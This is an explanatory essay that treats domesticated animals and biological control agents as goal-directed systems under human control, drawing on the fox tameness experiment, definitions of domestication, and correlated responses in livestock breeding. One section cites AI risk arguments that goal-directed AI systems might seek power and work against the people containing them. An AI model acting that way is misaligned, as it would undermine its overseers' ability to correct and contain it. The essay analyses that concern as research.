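# Domesticated animals and biological control agents as goal-directed systems under human control

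## Animals as agents that people use but did not design

Domesticated animals and biological control agents, the living organisms that people use to suppress a pest or weed, are among the oldest examples of people using things that have their own goals. A guard dog, for example, patrols a yard while its owner sleeps, and if an intruder slips behind the shed, it runs round the other side. A less successful example is the cane toad, a large toad native to Central and South America, which Australian sugar scientists released in Queensland in 1935 in the hope that it would eat the beetles that damage sugar cane. The toad hunts at night, turning towards prey that moves and creeping after prey that retreats. Unlike the toad, the dog comes from a long line of animals that people kept, and it can be taught when to stop. But both animals pursue goals that nobody designed into them, by whatever route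 is open.

### Telling a goal from a reflex

A goal-directed system adjusts its behaviour to bring about certain outcomes when circumstances change. The response to change matters most, because it distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from a fixed response, which runs to its end whether or not it still achieves anything. For example, a greylag goose that has begun to roll a stray egg back to its nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away halfway.

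*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper's smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change goes left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe also produces an outcome, since it stops the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would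 not adapt if the pipe were widened.

The simplest way to run such a test on real animals is to block the straight path to something the animal wants and see whether it goes round. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reports at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. In one of the earliest, dogs could see their owner through a window and had to use the door of the house to reach him. In another, dogs and chimpanzees usually went round a wire fence, while chickens often pushed straight at the food behind it, though in later experiments chicks a few days old detoured well. The review cites only one source on toads, for the finding that they detour more readily when the goal is farther away.

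Passing the test does not prove that an animal has foresight. Kabadayi and colleagues describe robots that faced the same four-compartment box as the chicks. The robots had no map and no stored position of the goal, yet 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment. The test therefore shows that an animal pursues a goal flexibly, but not how it does so. That is enough for someone building a fence, who only needs to know whether the dog will get round it.

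*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that every system with outputs can be described as goal-directed, so whether it "meaningfully" has a goal depends on a reference point that somebody has to pick. Suppose someone replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. The thermostat behaves as before, so by the test of Kenton and colleagues it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do pass the test. The observer therefore has to decide where the system ends and which changes count. This is fairly easy with working animals, because the changes that count are the ones people impose or run into, such as a fence, a muzzle, or a field where the beetles are out of reach.

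### Selected goals and designed goals

Kenton and colleagues concluded from the example of a thermostat that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them. An engineer designs a thermostat with a purpose in mind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example of a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. In the classic programs, a programmer wrote down what counts as a win, so the program's goal was designed, as the thermostat's was.

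An animal's goals come from selection rather than design. A selected goal is a drive that exists because animals with it survived or reproduced, or because people kept them. Over a very long time, toads that snapped at small moving things ate better and left more young than toads that did not. This is blind selection, which works through survival and reproduction alone, without anyone choosing. It gave toads an appetite for prey in general. The sugar scientists wanted fewer cane beetles, and they had to guess whether this appetite would lead toads to control the beetles in a cane field.

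In artificial selection, people decide which animals reproduce. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, trace the term to Moravian sheep breeders, among whom Christian Carl André proposed *künstliche Zuchtwahl* in 1812. Charles Darwin later distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a type they have in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they value and getting rid of the others. He thought unconscious selection might well have been the more powerful. Natural selection also continues among animals in human care, since some die young or fail to breed for reasons nobody chose.

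Artificial selection does not turn a selected goal into a designed one. A breeder who wants a loyal guard cannot pick loyalty out of a litter. The breeder picks the pup that barks at strangers and stays near the house, and accepts whatever inner drive produced that conduct. Such a trait is a proxy, a measurable trait that the selector uses in place of what is really wanted. The choice can also bring along a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another. (AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, a procedure of repeated small changes that reduce a measured error, and whether this resembles breeding is disputed.)

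### Tame, domesticated and feral

An animal is tame if it tolerates people, whatever its ancestry. An article from the Penn Museum describes several old male Cape buffalo in a Ugandan park that moved into the rangers' yards for the cut grass. Boys rode them, and housewives shooed them from the front doors with brooms. Working elephants are tame in the same sense, since people have typically caught them as adults and broken them to work rather than bred them. A population is domesticated if it has changed over generations through breeding under human control or influence. Feral animals descend from domesticated animals but live and breed without human control.

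Biologists and archaeologists agree about the buffalo but disagree about how to define domestication. Older definitions were mostly based on human control of an animal's feeding, protection and reproduction. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) keeps a version of this, in which one species controls another's fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring) to gain resources or services. Two proposals published in May 2025 leave control out of the definition.

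Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that between 76 and 83 per cent of all dogs live outside direct human control. They define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made environment, and call a population domestic only if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. Under this definition, bed bugs are domestic but horses are not, because herds can sustain themselves without people. A half-wild barn cat is not feral, because it still depends on the barn. Feral populations are those that have evolved out of this dependence, as the dingo's ancestors did in Australia.

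Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, define domestication much more broadly, as a change in heritable traits in a population over time that results from interactions with humans. Taming does not count because it is not inherited. Feral populations still count because, in the researchers' view, evolution does not run backwards. Urban foxes and birds at feeders also count if their fear of people has declined through heritable change.

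In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) reply to critics by challenging the rival definition. They observe that goldfish in a pond without pike will probably keep up their numbers, and ask whether all goldfish are therefore wild. The objection has force because the rival definition makes an animal's status depend on which predators live nearby. Their own definition avoids this problem but includes a great part of life on Earth, which they accept.

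Researchers can study control without settling this dispute, but they need to check case by case whether people control a population's breeding. Under either of the new definitions, a population can be fully domesticated while no one decides which of its members breed. Lord and colleagues' definition also draws attention to dependence, another hold that people may have over animals. A population that would die out without houses, fields and refuse depends on people even where nobody commands it.

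### Biological control

Biological control uses animals that nobody has bred for obedience. In classical biological control, people permanently introduce a foreign natural enemy of a pest or weed. The pest is often a foreign species that arrived without its natural enemies, so people usually look for one of them in the pest's home range. The introduced enemy must survive, breed and spread without help to keep suppressing the pest after funding ends.

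Other programmes rely on repeated releases. A greenhouse grower with whitefly can buy *Encarsia formosa*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in young whiteflies, and release more wasps as needed during the season. The wasps may breed in the greenhouse for some months, but growers do not rely on them to persist. If the wasps do not control the whitefly well enough, the grower can stop buying them. People cannot end a classical introduction this way once the species is established, so it is very important to know its host range beforehand. The host range is the set of species that a biological control agent will attack. A wide host range raises the odds of non-target effects, which are harm to species that the introduction was not meant to affect.

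### The argument from goalless technologies

These cases bear on an argument that the good record of past technologies is no guide to AI. The argument is roughly that past technologies, even dangerous ones, had no goals, so when they failed, they did not work against the people trying to contain the failure. On this view, that is a large part of why people could learn to run them safely, whereas AI systems with goals might work against those people. Bridges and boilers would therefore be the wrong reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one).

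*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts tools such as hammers and toasters with AI systems that act by themselves towards open-ended goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, which "remains passive", with capable agents that actively seek power over their surroundings. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nuclear weapons are much easier to manage than superintelligent AI, partly because the weapons do not make plans, do not replicate themselves and are not smarter than humanity.

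Even if the argument is right about boilers and bombs, history may still offer useful precedents, because people have used things with goals of their own for thousands of years. A guard dog acts on its own drives, and so does a released toad, which also reproduces. Animals therefore have two of the features that Yudkowsky and Soares find missing from nuclear weapons, goals and self-replication, but not the third, superior intelligence. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, made the comparison with animals for a different reason. Darling told the radio programme Science Friday that artificial intelligence is not like human intelligence at all, and that the history of domesticating and working with animals is a better guide to it than comparison with people.

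One reply is that animals have goals in too weak a sense to count. The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a spectrum and holds that animals do not really make long-range plans with subgoals, such as stopping people from interfering. This may be a little too strong. Kabadayi and colleagues cite work on rats that pause at an unfamiliar fork in a maze and look back and forth while cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, encode the outcomes ahead. But choosing a path through a maze is much simpler than plotting against a keeper.

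How well have people controlled the goal-directed systems they bred or released, and what methods did they use? Would those methods still work on systems that may become more capable than the people who select them?

### Four points of control

People can intervene at four points in the life of a working or released animal. The first is the choice of stock, meaning which species to use and which individuals to keep. People choosing a guard dog build on many generations of selective breeding. An elephant catcher chooses among wild animals, and a biological control programme chooses among natural enemies whose feeding habits natural selection has already fixed.

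Training is the next point of control, and it works on the individual animal. A handler can teach a dog whom to challenge and when to let go, but the dog's offspring do not inherit the lesson, so each new dog has to learn it. People who release insects or toads into the field cannot train them, so they can get the right behaviour only through their choice of species.

Testing an animal before release is meant to reveal how it will behave while people can still restrain it. A buyer may have a stranger approach a young dog and watch how it reacts. Entomologists quarantine a candidate insect and offer it species other than the pest to learn its host range. Both tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage. A mistake is far more serious with the insect, since the owner of a dangerous dog can still chain it up.

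Whether the first three efforts last depends on control of reproduction. A breeder who decides which dogs mate can correct a bad choice in the next litter or end the line. The greenhouse grower has cruder control and can only decide whether to buy more wasps. In classical biological control, people deliberately give up control of reproduction, and natural selection then acts on the descendants. In a 2026 paper on AI systems that could evolve, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a corresponding distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

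## Breeding animals to be tame

A keeper who tames wolves or buffalo must start again with each animal, whereas breeding changes the young before anyone has handled them. Breeding can succeed only if animals in a population differ in how readily they accept people and pass some of that difference on to their young.

### The breeder's equation

The effect of one round of selection depends on how strictly the breeder chooses and on how much of the trait the parents pass on. The breeder's equation combines the two:

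R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average score of the animals the breeder picks as parents minus the average score of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in scores, between 0 and 1, that comes from genetic differences that offspring reliably inherit. The response, R, is the resulting change in the population's average score from one generation to the next.

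Suppose a population has an average tameness score of 2, the breeder picks parents averaging 5, and the heritability is 0.3. Then S is 5 − 2 = 3, R is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the next generation averages 2.9. The young score well below their parents because the parents could not pass on most of what made them unusually tame. Some had gentler handlers, and some happened to be calm on the day of the test. With a heritability of 0, breeding from the calmest animals would not change the average, even over many generations.

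Small gains add up, however. If S and the heritability stay the same, the average reaches 5.6 after four rounds, which is higher than the average of the first parents. Selection can produce animals unlike any of the founders without new mutations, because it brings together in one animal gene variants that were scattered among many. The gains shrink once the animals become so alike that the breeder has little to choose between. The equation predicts how far the average score will move, but not what will change inside the animals to move it.

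### The Siberian fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk. He wanted to know whether selection for tameness alone would produce the drooping ears and patchy coats found in many domesticated animals. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death and described its first 40 years and 45,000 foxes in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

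The founders were 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. Most came from a fur farm in Estonia. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most farm foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few came forward to explore it. Belyaev started with the calmest foxes he could find.

Testing began when a pup was one month old. An experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke and handle it while it ate, first in a cage and then in an enclosure with other pups, where it could go to the person or to another fox. The staff repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then assigned it to one of three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit when someone tried to handle them. Class II foxes let people pet them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.

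Trut's group bred only the tamest foxes, which in the years before 1999 typically meant no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. Selling the pelts of the rejected foxes paid most of the costs. The group did not train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with only brief, timed contact with people, so that any change in the line would come from breeding. It also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding.

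Selection this strict should work quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 5 per cent of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 per cent of females about 1.4. Each parent supplies half the genes, so S is the midpoint, roughly 1.7. Trut's group estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to an experimenter was genetic. If that figure is used as the heritability, the response is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, the foxes would be about six standard deviations tamer on average than the founders, if the variation did not decrease. This estimate is rough, but it shows how ten generations could produce foxes tamer than any in the original herd.

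By the sixth generation, some pups were tamer than the top class described. Before they were a month old, they whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters as a dog puppy would. Trut's group added a new class for them, the "domesticated elite". The first two figures below come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* and the rest from Trut.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
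|---|---|
| 6 | about 2% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

Trut's group tested whether the foxes were learning tameness from their mothers. They gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between vixens that reacted differently to people. If the pups of aggressive parents stay aggressive even when a gentle vixen carries and raises them, upbringing cannot be the main cause of their behaviour. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* reports that these experiments confirmed a genetic basis. Later, researchers crossed tame foxes with aggressive ones and bred the offspring back to tame foxes, and tame behaviour reappeared in some of the descendants but not others.

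The aggressive foxes in these crosses came from a second line, which the institute had bred for hostility to people since the late 1960s. It kept this line because ordinary farm herds drift towards tameness. Vicious foxes are hard to handle, so even a farmer who selects only for fur tends to get rid of them, which Darwin would have called unconscious selection. For comparison, the institute also kept a third population without deliberate selection on behaviour. Farm life alone cannot explain the change, because the two selected lines came from similar stock and lived on the same farm but moved in opposite directions.

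Researchers have identified some of the biological changes in the tame foxes. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but pups from the tame line do so at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were little more than half those of the comparison foxes, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. Belyaev and Trut chose pups by their behavior rather than by either of these traits, but a later onset of fear and a weaker stress response were two of the things that could make a pup behave tamely.

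### Whether tameness brings floppy ears with it

Darwin noticed that different domesticated mammals share features that are rare in the wild, such as piebald coats and drooping ears. Biologists now call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev believed they were a by-product of selection for tameness, and the results from his foxes seemed to support this. Trut reported that white patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and then by shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits were rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes in 10,000 to a few in 100.

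In *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) proposed that tameness and the physical traits that accompany it have a single cause in the neural crest, a group of cells that forms along the back of the early embryo and then migrates through the body. Some of these cells become pigment cells, some become bone and connective tissue in the face, and some form the inner part of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline. An animal whose neural crest cells are fewer or slower to migrate may have weaker adrenal glands and so be less fearful. A breeder who picks calm animals would then unknowingly pick animals with a shortage of these cells. The same shortage would leave patches of skin without pigment, ears without enough support to stand up, and a shorter face.

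Trut and a colleague found that a gene variant called Star, which produces white markings in foxes, delays the migration of future pigment cells by about two days, and the late cells may die. This fits the part of the hypothesis about pigment, but it does not show that such variants also make foxes calmer, as the hypothesis requires.

The foxes' history weakens the case further. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the founders' ancestry to Prince Edward Island, Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton set up a fox farm in 1887. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. A 1922 photograph shows Frank holding a silver fox in his arms. Decades before Belyaev began, the island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes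 had floppy ears.

Lord and colleagues counted a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appeared or spread rapidly once selection for tameness began, was more common in the selected population, and was more common among the tamer animals within that population. None of the foxes' traits met all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Ears that were slow to stand up were about equally rare in the two groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Nobody had published data on whether tamer foxes within the selected line were more likely to have white patches or curled tails.

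The Canadian history disproves the popular story that selection for tameness created these traits from nothing, but selection may still have made some of them more common. Lord and colleagues point to chance to explain the twelvefold difference in white patches. Both herds descended from few animals, and in a small population a gene variant can become common by luck. Comparing one selected line with one unselected line cannot separate the two explanations, but comparing several independently selected lines could. Rats provide a partial check. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a line of wild-caught rats selected for tameness as a successful repeat of the fox experiment, with changes in physiology and brain chemistry that were not selected for. But according to Lord and colleagues, when researchers mapped the genes of such rats, they found that white spotting and reduced fear were not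 inherited together.

In *Straw Foxes*, Zeder (2020) disputed the critique, as did Trut and colleagues. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) answered in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* that the syndrome was an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accepted some of the points about the foxes but thought the three conditions too strict. They argued that almost all domesticated animals share a small core of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons behind this core used the wrong wild animal. For example, domestic horses seemed to have smaller brains than Przewalski's horses, but Przewalski's horses turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic horses. They concluded that tameness is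 the only trait all domesticated animals clearly share, and that this is partly a matter of definition.

Even writers who accept a core syndrome may reject the neural crest as its cause. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, pointed out that traits can change together without sharing a gene, because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. In chickens, several domestication traits at first seemed to map to the same places on the chromosomes, but more generations of crossing shuffled the chromosomes further and showed that those places contained separate genes lying close together. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) proposes instead that the syndrome arises because domestication disrupts how animals reproduce.

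None of this affects the main result about behaviour. Kukekova (2012) noted that farm foxes mostly kept their fear and aggression toward people through decades of captive breeding, until Belyaev selected against these traits. Correlated responses do occur, and some are harmful, as in farm animals bred for a single product. But the evidence gives breeders little reason to treat a white blaze or a floppy ear as a sign of a gentle animal.

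### Why people domesticated so few large mammals

Belyaev's foxes became tame quickly partly because fur farmers had already done the hardest part, which was getting foxes to live and breed in captivity. According to Lord and colleagues, most of the early Canadian farmers' foxes would not breed, and the females often ate their young. Dalton and Oulton succeeded only after they built large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. By 1959 the farm population had been selected for its ability to live and breed in captivity for some seventy years.

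The Novosibirsk group had much more trouble when they started with wild animals. Trut reported that only eight of the 50 river otters they caught contributed to the next generation. Among wild-caught rats, only 14 per cent had offspring that lived to adulthood. But the rats came from stock that lived close to people, and their behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations. The otters had no such history, and the group gave up on them. The breeder's equation applies only to animals that reproduce, so selecting tame otters has no effect if they never mate.

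In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 large plant-eating or omnivorous land mammals, of which people had domesticated only 14. Diamond argued that a species must meet every one of several requirements. It must eat food that people can afford to supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, stay calm in an enclosure, and live in ranked groups in which a person can take the top place. Elephants grow too slowly. Ten generations of elephants would take centuries, whereas ten generations of foxes take about ten years because a fox can breed before it is a year old.

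The Penn Museum article on the origins of domestication takes almost the opposite view, that people could probably have domesticated most birds and all social mammals if they had made the effort. Egyptian artists drew giraffes on neck-ropes, for example, and Swedes once used domestic moose to carry the winter post. The article's explanation is that the early stages of domestication wasted energy, and people who already had sheep, goats, pigs and cattle had no reason to go through them again for a gazelle. Temper also cannot explain why animals that barely flee from people, such as manatees, remain undomesticated.

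The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the article also lists features that suited some animals to domestication from the start. Cattle, sheep and goats are social, and the microbes in their stomachs let them live on fodder that would starve most other animals. Gazelles stay jumpy even after taming. If the obstacle was the effort required, features like these largely determined how much was needed. We cannot tell from history whether a determined people could have domesticated the zebra, but the work with foxes and otters shows how much the same breeders' results depended on the animals they started with.

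The choice of individuals matters as well as the choice of species. Lord and colleagues cite a study that bred dogs for nervousness and changed their behaviour within three generations by starting with dogs that were already nervous. A breeder with only a few generations to work with would therefore benefit from searching carefully for suitable founders before breeding begins.

### Dogs and hand-raised wolves

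Dogs descend from wolves, so hand-raised wolves show how much rearing can tame an animal without selective breeding. They can become quite tame. The Penn Museum article mentions a wolf pup that grew up playful and affectionate in a city family with children and dogs. But dogs and wolves still differ when researchers raise them in the same way, and the evidence for some of these differences is stronger than for others.

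The best evidence concerns gaze. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) reviews several studies in which dogs looked at people more than wolves of the same age and upbringing did. In one study, this was true even though the wolves had had much more human contact. Some of these results come from a task that the animal cannot solve, such as opening a sealed box. Wolves are more persistent, so they may look at people less simply because they are still working on the box. The review reports similar differences in other settings, which suggests that persistence is not the whole explanation.

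The evidence on whether wolves attach to people is mixed. A project in Budapest gave each wolf pup its own foster parent, who raised it at home for its first two to four months. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* (2017) describes a test by Topál and colleagues of these wolves at 16 weeks and of dogs raised in a similar way. After a separation, the dogs greeted their owner differently from a stranger, while the wolves made no particular distinction. But Hall and colleagues found that wolf pups of three, five and seven weeks did distinguish their carer from a stranger. They suggested that young wolves can attach to people and that domestication made this capacity last into adulthood. That would fit the foxes, whose breeding also changed the timing of early social development.

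Researchers disagree most about pointing. In the usual test, a person points to one of two containers and the animal chooses one. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi and colleagues, 2009) found that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups also bit the handler more. A wolf can therefore do badly even if it understands the gesture. More recently, Salomons and colleagues reported that dog puppies follow gestures better than wolf puppies, and Hansen Wheat and colleagues objected that the dog puppies may just be more willing to approach a stranger. *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (2023) defends the original result by noting that the youngest dog puppies, which had not yet gone to live in a home, still did better than wolves with more human contact. It also concedes that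 species and temperament are so closely correlated in the data that statistics cannot separate their effects.

Animals don't have to be bred for tameness to use human signals. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, well-socialised wolves can use them, and some dolphins and seals seem to understand that the signals are meant to communicate. These animals have typically spent years in intensive contact with people. Breeding seems to let a dog learn the skill sooner, with less effort from its keeper and less struggling and biting. But the wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct, as Lord, Larson and Karlsson point out, so some of the differences between dogs and living wolves may be older than domestication.

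### What the fox breeders selected

Belyaev and Trut selected foxes for what they did when a person offered food and tried to stroke them. The resulting disposition did carry over to situations outside the test. A few pups that researchers raised in homes or in the laboratory became good-tempered and as devoted as dogs, Trut reported, and foxes that escaped from the farm for days all came back in the end. (They probably could not have survived in the wild, so their return may have owed as much to hunger as to affection.)

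The friendliness was limited to people, however. When Trut's group tested pups together in an enclosure, the pups snarled fiercely at one another while competing for the handler's attention. The breeders had no reason to reject them for this under the test, which measured only how a pup treated the person.

The test measured even friendliness to people only indirectly. A pup could score well because it felt little fear or because it enjoyed company, and the breeders kept it either way. They did not need a fox that understood what is good for a person, and they had no way to find one, because the score did not depend on whether the experimenter came to harm. A fox that would have gone for help if its keeper collapsed could have received the same score as one that would have kept begging for attention.

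## What selection on a measured trait brings with it

The fox breeders' score left out much, including how the pups treated each other. But choosing parents by a score can also change traits outside it, including some that nobody recorded. These changes are called correlated responses, and Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) remarked in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that they occur almost every time.

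### How an unchosen trait changes

Two traits can be genetically tied because one gene affects both or because, as with some of the chickens' domestication traits, their genes are neighbours. In either case, breeders can predict the correlated response, CR, with a formula that extends the breeder's equation:

CR = i · hX · hY · rA · σY

X is the trait the breeder selects on, and Y is the trait that changes with it. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents are above the average for X, in standard deviations. The terms hX and hY are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation, rA, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. The term σY is the standard deviation of Y, so the result is in Y's units.

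Only part of the parents' advantage in X is genetic, so parents i standard deviations above average for X are only i · hX genetic standard deviations above it. A fraction rA of this genetic advantage carries over to Y. Multiplying by hY and σY converts the result from genetic standard deviations into measurable differences in the animals.

A breeder who keeps the best fifth of the animals applies a selection intensity of roughly 1.4. If both heritabilities are 0.25 and the genetic correlation is 0.4, then CR is 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14 standard deviations per generation. The selected trait rises by 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, so Y rises two fifths as fast. If nothing else changed, after ten generations the average animal's Y would be 1.4 standard deviations above the original mean, higher than in about nine tenths of the original animals. With a genetic correlation of −0.4, Y would fall at the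 same rate.

Breeders cannot determine the genetic correlation just by observing their herd, because the environment also causes traits to correlate. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives the formula for the observed correlation, which combines the genetic and environmental correlations. Suppose that farm conditions push the two traits in the example in opposite directions, with an environmental correlation of −0.2. The observed correlation is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.05. The breeder would see almost no relation between the traits, but selection would still raise Y every generation. Geneticists can estimate the genetic correlation from data on relatives or from selection experiments, but the estimates are seldom precise and may not hold in another population.

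Some correlated responses are beneficial. Rauw and colleagues cite a study of pigs in which faster growth was genetically correlated with heavier piglets, which survive better. Problems arise when the correlation is unfavourable and nobody is monitoring the other trait.

### Hens that injure their cage-mates

Laying hens peck at one another's feathers, and sometimes they break the skin and kill. A breeder who keeps several hens to a cage might select those that live longest and lay the most eggs. A hen may do well because she is healthy or because she bullies the others, and the breeder can't tell which from her record. If the selected hens are bullies, their daughters will be caged together.

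Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, describe a way to put this into numbers. They separate the effect of a hen's genes on her own survival (AD) from their effect on the survival of each cage-mate (AS). In a cage of n birds, her total breeding value, TBV, is:

TBV = AD + (n − 1) · AS

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life but take 2 days from each of her eight cagemates. Her net effect on the cage is 10 − 16 = −6 days. A breeder who looks only at the hen's own lifespan would breed from her, and flocks bred from such hens would die sooner.

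In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir changed the unit of selection by housing hens with the same father together and keeping or rejecting each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

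Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The daily laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 per cent, but even at the old rate a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died at about the same rate as unselected hens kept alone (9.1 per cent). Muir inferred that trimming the selected hens' beaks, the usual precaution against pecking, would not reduce their deaths any further.

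The unselected hens never faced cage-mates, which weakens the comparison. Ellen and colleagues point out that deaths from pecking vary a lot with light, crowding and climate. Better conditions may therefore account for some of the fall from 68 per cent. But in the seventh generation, Craig and Muir put selected, unselected and commercial hens in shared cages, and the selected hens had significantly better plumage. This is good evidence that the birds had changed genetically, though we can't tell from it how much of the fall in deaths was genetic.

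Muir's method works partly because the cage-mates were sisters. A hen that pecks her sisters to death lowers the score of her own family, which carries many of the same genes. Ellen and colleagues used published genetic estimates to predict how many days one round of selection would add to average survival, at an intensity of 1:

| What the breeder selects | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
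|---|---|---|---|
| Best individuals, purebred hens | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Best individuals, crossbred hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Best cages, purebred hens | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |
| Best cages, crossbred hens | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

Selecting the best individuals backfires in the crossbred hens because their genes for living longer tend to harm their cage-mates. The purebred lines did not show this tendency, so selecting the best individuals is not always a mistake. The pattern also varies between species, and in mink the animals that bite more also get bitten more.

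Muir later showed a similar failure in living birds by selecting two lines of Japanese quail for body weight. One line was bred from birds with the best total breeding values, which include a bird's effect on its group-mates, and the other from birds with the best direct values, which ignore that effect. After six generations, the line selected on total values was significantly heavier and had slightly lower mortality. The line selected on direct values was, if anything, a little lighter than at the start, and more of its birds died.

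Commercial breeding has produced smaller gains. Breeding companies usually house candidate hens alone to count each hen's eggs, so a candidate cannot peck other hens. Ellen and colleagues describe a six-generation trial that worked around this by judging each candidate on how long her relatives, whose beaks were untrimmed, survived in family cages. In the three generations that allowed a comparison, hens bred for high survival outlived hens bred for low survival by 26 to 29 days. Compared with unselected hens, however, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. The breeders could not select strictly because they had to choose parents before most of the deaths.

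Selecting directly against pecking also works. In one experiment it significantly reduced pecking within three generations, but it requires someone to watch the hens. Researchers often score feather damage instead, according to *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis*. This takes less work, but it identifies the hens that get pecked better than the hens that peck, because a hen's feather damage comes mostly from other hens pecking her.

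### What breeding for production did to livestock

Broilers, chickens bred for meat, often have leg disorders. Rauw and colleagues report a comparison of a 1991 commercial strain with a line dating from 1957 that had not been selected for growth. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage in the shin bone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the others. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The choice of trait also seems to matter. In another study, 28 per cent of males from a line selected for body weight had severe cases, compared with 3 per cent of males from a line selected for feed efficiency.

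Breeding for growth has also left the broilers' parents hungry. *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* reports that broilers live for six to eight weeks and their parents for 60 to 70 weeks. The parents carry the same genes for fast growth and a strong appetite. If they ate freely, many would become obese and develop heart disease, leg disorders or poor fertility, so farmers ration their feed. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* cites earlier research showing that growing parents may get as little as 20 to 25 per cent of what they would choose to eat. Some farms feed them only on alternate days.

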